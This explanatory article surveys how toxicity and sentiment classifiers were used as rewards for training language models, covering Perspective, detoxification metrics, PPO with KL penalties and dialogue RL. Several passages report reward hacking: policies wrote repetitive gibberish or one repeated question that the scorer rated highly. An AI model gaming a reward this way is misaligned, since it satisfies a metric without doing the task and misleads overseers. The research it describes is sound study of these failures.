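# Toxicity Classifiers as Rewards for Language Models, 2019–2023

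## Background on toxicity classifiers and reward-based training

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely readers are to find a piece of text rude, disrespectful or otherwise toxic. Companies first built these classifiers to help moderate comment sections. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers also used them to train language models to write text that the classifiers score as harmless, which they call detoxification. Some used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Others labeled each training text according to its score, or used the score during the model's initial training on web text.

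Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later became a standard way to train chatbots, works in much the same way, but its reward comes from a model trained on people's judgments of which output is better. The detoxification experiments are therefore an early record of what happens when a language model is trained to improve an automatic score of its text, including cases of reward hacking, where the score improved without any improvement in the writing. It is less clear whether they were also a forerunner of preference training, since several detoxification papers took their methods from preference research.

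### How a language model comes to produce abuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 that most of these experiments used, has about 50,000 of them. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

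$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written.

Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to make a very large body of text, mostly web pages, as probable as possible. This objective doesn't distinguish courteous pages from abusive ones, so the model learns to imitate both. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, scored GPT-2's training corpus and found 4.3% of its documents toxic, against 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus. At least 40,000 of the documents had circulated on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later quarantined. A few per cent is enough to affect what the model writes. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the most toxic of 100 outputs scored 0.65 for toxicity on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some prompts that led every model in the study to produce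 toxic text looked innocent, and just ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

### Building a toxicity classifier

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, collected the data behind most of the classifiers in this literature. When the comment-hosting company Civil Comments closed in 2017, it released its archive of about 1.8 million comments, and Jigsaw then paid people to rate them. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten raters saw each comment, and more than 100 saw some of them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives Jigsaw's definition of toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation.

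A comment's label is the fraction of its raters who called it toxic. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives two examples: a comment with the line "Who would read a book by a woman" has a score of 0.83, while "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" has 0.0. The fraction measures agreement among raters, and severity only indirectly. A label of 0.3 means that three in ten raters called the comment toxic, not that all ten found it mildly toxic.

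Developers build the classifier by adding a final layer to a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers. This layer outputs a single score $s$ between 0 and 1. Training lowers the cross-entropy between the score and the label $\ell$, which is $-[\ell \log s + (1-\ell)\log(1-s)]$. This loss is smallest when $s$ equals $\ell$, so the network learns to predict the share of raters who would object. Many researchers simplify the labels first. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, counted a comment as toxic at 0.5 or above and as non-toxic only at exactly 0. This left 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments and excluded roughly 396,000 contested ones, to which a minority of raters had objected.

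The best-known classifier is Perspective, a free online service (API) that Jigsaw has offered since 2017. A program sends it text and gets back scores. The version that Gehman and colleagues used was a convolutional network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor, a transformer that reads raw bytes instead of words and so copes better with misspellings and emojis. Jigsaw trained it on 38 million comments with human toxicity labels.

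Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw calibrates the output. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalises scores against a dataset that is half toxic, which no real corpus resembles. The effect can be large. If one text in twenty is toxic and the classifier separates the classes as well as it did on the balanced data, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of $0.9 \times 0.05 / (0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95)$, or about 32%, and a score of 0.5 to only 5%. The texts still rank in the same order, which is what matters most for a reward, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 is a convention.

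Jigsaw also kept retraining Perspective, so the same text could get different scores at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), rescored an old set of prompts with a newer version of the service. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

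As of October 2026, the service is due to close on 31 December. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no help with migration. The notice is undated, but in it Jigsaw promised to answer usage requests until February 2026, so it must have been posted by then. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to recompute the scores in the papers of 2020–2023, though Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

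Detoxify, released by Unitary in 2020, is the main open alternative. It was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Anyone can download a fixed version and run it without a quota, which suits a training loop that needs a score for every sample. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used its "unbiased" variant, a 124-million-parameter RoBERTa network trained on the Civil Comments ratings. The name refers to an attempt to correct a known fault of toxicity classifiers, which tend to score harmless sentences as toxic when they mention, for example, gay or Muslim people.

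### Measures of toxicity, fluency and variety

RealToxicityPrompts supplied the test that nearly all later papers adopted. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web text, spread evenly over four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. The first half is the prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Two figures come out:

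- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

An invented example with four prompts and five samples each shows the calculation.

| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Maximum | At least one ≥ 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.12, 0.08, 0.62, 0.10 | 0.62 | yes |
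| B | 0.03, 0.04, 0.02, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.07 | no |
| C | 0.41, 0.48, 0.22, 0.30, 0.36 | 0.48 | no |
| D | 0.81, 0.15, 0.93, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.93 | yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.07 + 0.48 + 0.93) / 4 = 0.525, and the toxicity probability is 2/4 = 0.5. But the average of all twenty scores is only 0.28, and four of the twenty continuations reach 0.5. Both measures depend on the highest score in each batch, so they make a model seem much more toxic than its typical output is. Prompt A counts as toxic because of one high-scoring continuation, while prompt C does not, even though its average is higher.

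Both measures also grow with the number of samples. If every continuation has the same chance $q$ of scoring 0.5 or more, the toxicity probability over $k$ samples is $1-(1-q)^k$. With $q$ at 2.6%, it is 0.48 for 25 samples, 0.41 for 20 and 0.23 for 10. These figures are rough because real prompts vary in risk, but they are a reason to check $k$ before comparing two papers. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.48 for the small GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. Faal and colleagues, with 20 samples and a subset of 2,000 such prompts, got 0.23 for a model of the same size. Using five fewer samples cannot explain that gap, and changes to Perspective between the two studies probably account for a good part of it. Comparisons with a baseline scored at the same time in the same paper are much safer.

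The test is also slow. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (May 2026), a replication that still relied on Perspective, reports a free quota of one query per second. At that rate, scoring 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts takes almost three days.

A model that wrote nothing but "thank you" would do superbly on both toxicity measures, so papers also report fluency and variety. Perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token,

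$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big),$$

and a value of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Papers use "perplexity" for two different tests. Gehman and colleagues measured the detoxified model's perplexity on held-out human text, and further training on non-toxic documents hardly changed GPT-2's score, from 18.04 to 18.57. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to measure the perplexity of text the detoxified model had generated. The same kind of further training, on a bigger GPT-2, gave a score of 31.21, against 11.31 for the untreated model. A model can evidently still predict ordinary text well while its own output becomes odd. Low perplexity doesn't prove quality either, since dull or repetitive text is easy to predict.

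Counting distinct n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) detects some of that repetition. Lu and colleagues divide the number of different n-grams in a text by the text's length. "You are kind and you are kind" has seven words and four different word pairs, so its score for pairs is 4/7, or about 0.57. Text from GPT-2 scores about 0.85 on the same measure.

### Filtering, steering and training

The simplest way to use a toxicity classifier is as a filter. A program generates several outputs and discards those that score above a toxicity threshold, or a developer removes toxic documents before training. Filtering outputs does not change the model, and any toxic text the classifier misses reaches the user.

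Steering intervenes earlier, while the model is choosing tokens, again without changing its weights. Training changes the weights, so that the model needs no classifier when people use it. Four methods from these two families recur as baselines in the later experiments:

- **PPLM** (Plug and Play Language Models) nudges GPT-2's internal activations at each step along the gradient of a small classifier.
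- **GeDi** uses a second language model, conditioned on class labels, and Bayes' rule to reweight every candidate for the next token.
- **DExperts** favours tokens that an "expert" model trained on non-toxic text finds likely and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text finds unlikely.
- **DAPT** (domain-adaptive pretraining) continues ordinary pretraining on non-toxic documents, in Gehman and colleagues' version about 150,000 from the least toxic 2% of a web corpus.

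Results for PPLM show how much the details of measurement matter. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.17 for it on non-toxic prompts, the lowest of any method they tested. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they drew only 10 samples per prompt instead of 25. Lu and colleagues' table, based on 25 samples and a larger GPT-2, lists 0.518 for PPLM and 0.520 for the untreated model.

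### Turning a score into a training signal

Neural networks normally learn by differentiation. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This does not work directly with a classifier's score for a finished text, because the text is sampled. The token probabilities change smoothly with the weights, but each draw produces one definite token. After a tiny change in a weight, the same random draw almost always yields the same token, so the score stays the same. In rare cases it yields a different token and the score jumps. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it cannot guide changes to the weights. PPLM avoids this problem because its classifier reads the model's activations, which are continuous. Perspective adds another obstacle because it returns only scores, not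 gradients.

A policy gradient avoids the problem by asking for something else. Here the model being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing the next token, and the score is the reward $R(y)$. Training aims to raise the average reward over everything the policy might write, $J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)$. This average is smooth in $\theta$, because $\theta$ enters only through the probabilities. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, its gradient is

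$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(y)\sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a program can estimate it by sampling texts and scoring them. The update then makes each text more probable in proportion to its reward. Training uses only the classifier's score $R(y)$, so the classifier can remain a black box.

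Suppose a policy writes a single word, either "kind" with reward 0.9 or "vile" with reward 0.1, each with probability one half. One weight (a logit) controls the choice, and raising it makes "kind" more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for "kind" and −0.5 for "vile". Multiplying each by its reward gives a gradient estimate of +0.45 when the sample is "kind" and −0.05 when it is "vile", and their average, 0.2, is the true gradient. But a sample of "vile" lowers the weight, making "vile" more likely, because even its small reward is positive. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of 0.5, corrects this without changing the average gradient, since both samples then give +0.2. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Faal and colleagues used a baseline equal to the reward of the text that the policy writes when it always picks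 the most likely token.

Long texts remain hard. One score covers the whole continuation, so an insult at the end lowers the probability of the harmless words before it too, and only many samples sort out which tokens were to blame. Large steps on such noisy estimates can wreck a policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the commonest policy-gradient method in this literature, limits the size of each update. It takes the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the new policy and under the policy that produced the sample, and maximises

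$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value that Faal and colleagues chose, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 10%. For a negative advantage the gain stops once the probability has fallen by 10%.

PPO's limit applies to one update at a time, and many small steps can still lead far away. Researchers therefore also keep a frozen copy of the original language model, the reference model, and charge the policy for its distance from it. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: draw texts from one distribution, and average how much more probable that distribution makes them than the other does, on a logarithmic scale. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_0$,

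$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives two words equal probability and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters, and papers use different orders. Faal and colleagues sample from the policy, as in the formula, and subtract a multiple of the log-ratio, called the KL penalty, from the reward. Lu and colleagues use the opposite order and sum the divergence over tokens. Korbak and colleagues sample from GPT-3, a much larger model, and use the divergence as a rough measure of general ability.

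## OpenAI's 2019 experiment with a sentiment classifier in place of a human judge

In September 2019 OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to train a language model on people's judgments of its writing. Because human judgments are slow to collect and nobody can write down the exact rule behind them, the team first used an automatic classifier in place of the human judge. They called this the mock sentiment task.

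The classifier measured sentiment (whether a text sounds positive or negative) rather than toxicity, but the experiment has the same design as later work on detoxification. GPT-2 is the policy, a fixed classifier's score is the reward, and PPO trains the policy with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model. Switching to a toxicity classifier changes only the reward. Because Ziegler and colleagues knew their reward function exactly, they could check how well training optimised it, which nobody can do with a human judge.

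### The classifier and the task

The classifier was a small Transformer with six layers. Ziegler and colleagues trained it on Amazon product reviews, in equal numbers of positive and negative ones, to predict which kind it was reading. As the reward they took its log odds that a text is positive,

$$r = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability. The log odds are 0 when $p$ is 50%, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 8.0 at 99.97%. On the probability scale, a move from 99% to 99.97% is worth only about 0.01, and training would hardly push for it. In log odds the same move is worth 3.4, more than the move from 50% to 90%. A reward of this kind goes on paying for text that the classifier already rates as almost certainly positive.

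The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and generated 24 more tokens. The classifier, which had been trained on product reviews rather than stories, then scored the excerpt and the continuation together.

For the main measurements, Ziegler and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They first trained it further on BookCorpus by next-token prediction, so that the reference model already wrote like a book. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the model's raw token scores by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. This favours likely tokens, so a choice between two tokens at 60% and 40% becomes 64% and 36%. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's code, describes an informal test without this scaling, in which the KL divergence rose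 faster than expected and performance got worse.

A standard run used 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024, or just under 2,000 batches. PPO went over each batch four times.

### The penalised reward

PPO did not maximise the classifier's score alone. It maximised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the excerpt, $y$ the continuation, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ the frozen reference model. (In the PPO formula above, $\rho$ stood for a ratio of probabilities. Here it is a model.) The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference model. Suppose a continuation scores 5.0 and the policy makes it 1,000 times as probable as the reference model does. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so with $\beta$ at 0.15 the penalty is about 1.0 and the continuation earns 4.0. If the reference model finds a continuation more probable than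 the policy does, the logarithm is negative and the policy gets a small bonus. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the logarithm is the KL divergence.

OpenAI's code applies the penalty for departing from the reference model at each token and adds the classifier's or reward model's score at the last token. Hugging Face illustrates this with the prompt "usually" and the three-token continuation ", he would". After one update, the tokens' log-probabilities might have moved by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 relative to the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.15 and a score of 0.4, the tokens' rewards are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. (Hugging Face's calculation omits the minus sign before $\beta$, which would reward departures from the reference model.) The total is the same as if the whole penalty were applied at the end, but the policy gets more precise feedback because each token's reward reflects its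 own departure.

Ziegler and colleagues, who took the penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others, give three reasons for it:

- It acts as an entropy bonus. The part $-\beta\log\pi$ pays the policy for spreading its probability over many continuations instead of always writing the same one.
- It keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward is valid. A score means little for text unlike anything the scorer learned from.
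- It is part of the definition of the task. The reward measures only how positive a text sounds, so coherence and relevance to the excerpt have to come from the reference model.

### Steering the penalty toward a target

A fixed $\beta$ made runs hard to compare. Two runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the divergence they wanted and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

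$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}, \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\big(D/D^{*} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\big),$$

where $D$ is the current divergence from the reference model, $D^{*}$ is the target, and the clip keeps the error $e$ between −0.2 and 0.2.

If the target is 8 nats, the current divergence is 12 nats and $\beta$ is 0.15 (the starting value that Hugging Face gives for OpenAI's style tasks), the divergence is 50% too high, but the clip limits the error to 0.2. The new $\beta$ is 0.15 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.153, which slightly increases the penalty for departing from the reference model. At a divergence of 8.4 nats, the error would be only 0.05, and $\beta$ would rise to 0.15075.

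No step can change $\beta$ by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. The controller starts by weakening the penalty, because the policy is initially identical to the reference model and the divergence is zero. $\beta$ shrinks by 2% a step until the divergence reaches 80% of the target. Fifty such steps would lower it from 0.15 to 0.055.

A controller this slow cannot stop a sudden jump in divergence. When Hugging Face trained the larger GPT-2 XL on the human-labelled version of the sentiment task, it aimed for a divergence of 6 nats, but one run reached 17.5. Hugging Face attributed this to PyTorch's standard version of the Adam optimiser, which took larger early steps than the version in OpenAI's original code.

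A divergence of 8 nats, the target in the mock task's learning curves, means a typical continuation from the policy is about 3,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model ($e^8 \approx 2{,}981$). Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.4 per token, which many small shifts in word choice can produce.

### Learning the classifier's taste from comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues used the mock task mainly to find out how many questions a judge would have to answer. They trained some policies with the classifier's log odds directly as the reward. For the others, a simulated human always picked whichever of four continuations of an excerpt the classifier scored highest. They trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the policy with PPO, using the reward model's scores instead of the classifier's.

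The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It scores all four continuations, and a softmax turns the scores into the probability that the judge picks each one:

$$P(\text{pick } b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

For instance, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give the first continuation a 64% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible.

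With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policies reached nearly the same classifier score as those trained on the classifier directly. This held for the 124-million-parameter model, averaged over five seeds, at a target of 8 nats. Early on, training sometimes progressed faster with the reward model than with the classifier. Direct training used 2 million scores, so there were at most 3% as many choices as scores, and each choice showed only which of four texts scored highest.

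This result has two limitations. The simulated human was consistent and made no mistakes, whereas real judges often disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues later collected human choices for a sentiment task, two hired labellers picked the same continuation out of four 38% of the time, and two of the paper's authors did so 62% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The classifier was also the final measure of success, so a high score shows that the reward model had learned to imitate the classifier, including any faults, but doesn't show that the text was good.

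Researchers have little reason to train a reward model on a classifier's simulated choices if the classifier runs quickly on their own machine. With a slow classifier, the extra step could save time. At Perspective's free rate of one query per second, scoring 2 million continuations would take 23 days, while simulating 20,000 choices among four continuations would take 22 hours.

### More reward at a greater distance

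Because the reward function was known, Ziegler and colleagues could also estimate the highest reward that any policy could achieve at a given KL divergence. They approximated the best policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and giving more weight to those with high scores. After a standard run of 2 million continuations, PPO fell well short of this limit. Longer training closed most of the gap.

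At larger divergences the policies earned still higher rewards, but Ziegler and colleagues could no longer estimate the highest possible reward, because the best policy at those divergences writes text that the reference model almost never produces. Reweighting the reference model's samples takes roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples for each excerpt, or about 3,000 at 8 nats and nearly 500 million at 20.

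The samples became less natural as the reward rose. Ziegler and colleagues did not quantify this loss. The reward did not reflect it either, so a researcher who watched only the classifier's score would have concluded that moving further from the original model was always better.

### Samples without a penalty

Without the penalty, the policy's continuations no longer depended on the excerpt. Ziegler and colleagues print two continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six are the same: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this policy's output a mean score of about +8.0, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

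They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for variety without comparing it to the reference model. They set a target of 30 nats over 24 tokens, or 1.25 nats per token, which is about as much variety as an even choice among three or four tokens. The policy reached this target by rearranging a small set of text, including the names Liam and Chloe, the fragment "prisingly" and the phrase "Love this ride". The mean score was again about +8.0.

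This is a clear example of reward hacking. The classifier had learned to tell good reviews from bad ones, but no reviewer writes like this, so its training had not taught it to give such text a low score. Words like "easily", "instantly" and "love this" may have come from praise in product reviews, though Ziegler and colleagues did not trace their source.

The run with the bonus also helps separate the three reasons for the KL penalty. Variety alone did not help, because gibberish can be as varied as prose. The comparison with the reference model was necessary. Suppose a policy always writes the same 24-token string, and the reference model gives each token a probability of 1 in 10,000. The log-ratio is then 24 × 9.2, or 221 nats. At a $\beta$ of 0.15, the penalty is 33 points, far more than the 8 points the classifier awards. Even at a $\beta$ of 0.04, the string would earn less than ordinary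 prose with a neutral score.

With the penalty, the policy trained on the classifier wrote recognisable fiction. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a constable at a police station. In one continuation he looks up at them "with a friendly smile", and in a less cheerful one a boy reports a kidnapping. Other samples still read a little like reviews, with one character saying "I thought it was a great story" and another saying "I love this whole room". The penalty kept the text fluent, but it could not make a review classifier a good judge of happy fiction. Human labellers preferred the output of a model trained on human choices in 77% of comparisons.

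### The sign-flip bug

The worst output in the paper came from a run with human labellers. Someone at OpenAI reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but that the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model therefore still wrote in natural language, but learned to write what the labellers liked least.

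The text's fluency makes sense if "the reward" means the whole quantity $R$, which already includes the penalty. Reversing $R$ flips the sign of both the score and the penalty. Reversing the penalty again restores it, so only the score remains reversed. If the penalty had been reversed only once, it would have rewarded the policy for moving away from the reference model.

| Version | What training maximises | Expected text |
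|---|---|---|
| Intended | $r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ | Positive and fluent |
| Whole reward reversed | $-r + \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ | Incoherent |
| Whole reward reversed, and penalty reversed again | $-r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ | Negative and fluent |

OpenAI has not published the faulty code, so this account is a reconstruction. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a popular video about the incident, offers a similar guess, that one minus sign was missing from a variable the program used for both the penalty and the total.

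The content of the output came from the labellers' instructions, which were to choose the most positive and happy continuation but to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The reward model learned to give such text very low scores, and the bug turned these into the highest rewards. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The penalty did not prevent this, because the reference model could also write explicit prose.

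The same bug in the mock task would more likely have filled the stories with complaints, since the Amazon classifier had learned only to tell praise from criticism. With a toxicity classifier as the reward, the bug would train the policy to write fluent abuse. The KL divergence can look normal in such a run because the penalty still keeps it low, so somebody has to read the samples.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post published with the paper, reports that the researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line. With a similar mechanism, a labeller who saw what the model was writing could have halted the training.

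## Dialogue models trained by reinforcement learning on toxicity and sentiment scores, 2019–2020

In September 2019, researchers at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab made a toxicity score part of a chatbot's reward. They believed their paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), was the first to use reinforcement learning to reduce toxicity in open-ended conversation. Members of the same group had already trained a chatbot on signs of enjoyment in logged human chats, such as laughter, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated that work with about three times as much data.

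### The chatbot and its toxicity classifier

Both lines of work used VHRED, a dialogue model made of three recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. The first network reads the user's latest message. The second keeps track of the conversation by updating its state once per message. The model computes a normal distribution from that state and draws a list of 600 numbers, $z$, from the distribution. The third network writes the reply word by word, guided by $z$. The model has a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 76.6 million parameters, compared with 124 million parameters for the smallest GPT-2.

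Saleh and colleagues pretrained VHRED on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat. Their toxicity classifier, much simpler than Perspective, combined Naive Bayes with logistic regression, a design that usually adds up evidence from single words and short phrases. It was trained on 160,000 comments from one of Jigsaw's public competitions. In slides for a 2020 conference talk, they said they penalised toxicity because a model that imitates human text well doesn't necessarily treat people well.

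During training, the model exchanged messages with a frozen copy of itself rather than with people. Each conversation started from a sentence in the training data, and each side wrote three replies because longer exchanges tended to drift off topic.

### Credit for words and for whole replies

A single score for a reply doesn't show whether the general idea or the wording earned it. Saleh and colleagues therefore treated each reply as two decisions: first the draw of $z$, then the words. They trained both with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, and called the method VHRL. With the same reward at both levels, as in their experiments, the loss is

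$$\mathcal{L} = -R\,\big(\alpha \ln p(z \mid s) + \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid z, s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the words of the reply, and $R$ the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly the reward affects each decision.

If one of the 600 numbers has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model draws 0.5, a positive $R$ moves the mean up toward 0.5 and a negative $R$ moves it down. The policy can therefore learn to favour a kind of reply without learning about each word separately. For comparison, Saleh and colleagues also trained a model with REINFORCE at the word level only. Neither version had a KL penalty to keep the policy near the pretrained model.

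Toxicity was one of five rewards. They trained some models on a single reward and others on a weighted sum of all five:

- **Repetition** (weight 0.5) penalised words that the bot had already used in earlier turns, apart from question words and very common words.
- **Questions** (0.25) paid for any reply that contained both a question word and a question mark.
- **Sentiment** (0.15) came from DeepMoji, a network that predicts which emojis suit a text.
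- **Similarity** (0.05) measured how close the reply was in meaning to the other speaker's message.
- **Toxicity** (0.05) was the classifier's probability that the reply was toxic, counted as a penalty.

### Less swearing, and one repeated question

Toxicity fell by about the same amount during training with VHRL and with word-level REINFORCE. Saleh and colleagues plotted the classifier's scores without giving exact values, but they also counted swear words in the replies to 10,000 test messages. The pretrained model swore in 1.5% of its replies, and training against toxicity cut this to less than 0.5%. The count is only a partial check on the classifier, because the classifier probably penalised many of the same words and the count would miss politely worded insults.

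A toxicity score also can't penalise a harmless reply for failing to answer the user. In one sample, a user wrote "you're an idiot", and the model trained with VHRL on toxicity alone replied "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me."

Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for two studies of human opinion. Each worker chatted with a bot for at least three turns and then rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and contingency (how well its replies fitted the user's messages). One study compared bots trained on each of the five rewards separately. Those trained only on toxicity scored 2.76 for quality with VHRL and 2.71 with word-level REINFORCE, but this study had no pretrained model as a baseline, so the effect of the toxicity reward alone on ratings is unknown. The other study tested the combined reward and included the baseline.

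| Model | Quality | Diversity | Sum of four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained VHRED | 2.84 | 4.43 | 14.27 |
| Word-level REINFORCE | 2.89 | 3.67 | 13.84 |
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.26 | 14.49 |

Quality hardly changed, and diversity fell much less with VHRL than with word-level training. Saleh and colleagues concluded that only VHRL reduced toxicity while raising the overall rating. But the rating rose by only 0.22 points on a scale from 4 to 28, and they give no margins of error. In the similar study by Jaques and colleagues, margins on a sum of five ratings were often close to 2 points, so it is safer to conclude only that VHRL did no clear harm.

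The reward for questions was the easiest to exploit. The word-level model trained only on this reward soon learned to repeat a single question. Raters gave it 2.39 for quality and 2.45 for diversity, the lowest scores of the ten bots in that study. Yet they also had their longest chats with it, and Saleh and colleagues had included chat length as a sign of engagement. The VHRL model trained on the same reward got the highest quality rating of the ten, 3.27, so whether a model exploits a crude reward depends partly on the training method.

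### Rewards from logged human chats

Jaques and colleagues wanted to train dialogue models on conversations with people instead of simulated ones, but without letting users train a live model. They cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users had taught to write abuse within a day in 2016. They therefore put more than 40 dialogue models online, logged the conversations, and trained a new policy on the log. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy cannot test its replies during training. The 2019 log had 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. The 2020 log had 46,061, of which 45,179 remained after the team removed profanity, invalid inputs and one-character responses.

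Users could vote replies up or down, but few did so often enough to provide a useful training signal. Jaques and colleagues looked instead for automatic scores that were higher for upvoted replies. They computed 30 candidates and trained on eight. Four had a weight of 0.15 each. Two of these penalized repetition (within a reply and across the conversation), and two rewarded similarity to the user's message (in meaning and in shared words). The other four, weighted 0.10 each, measured the bot's sentiment, the bot's questions, the user's sentiment, and the user's laughter, counted as strings such as "ha" and "lol".

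Toxicity, measured with the classifier that Saleh and colleagues used, was a candidate reward but was not among the eight chosen. It was also not among the seven rewards of the 2019 version, which were questions, coherence, user laughter, user sentiment, improvement in sentiment, length of the user's answers and length of the conversation, each weighted between 0.12 and 0.16. The team relied on filtering the log to keep abuse out of the policy. They did not explain why they left toxicity out, but if few logged replies were toxic, they could hardly have learned from the votes that users disliked toxicity.

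### Why a fixed log inflates the estimates

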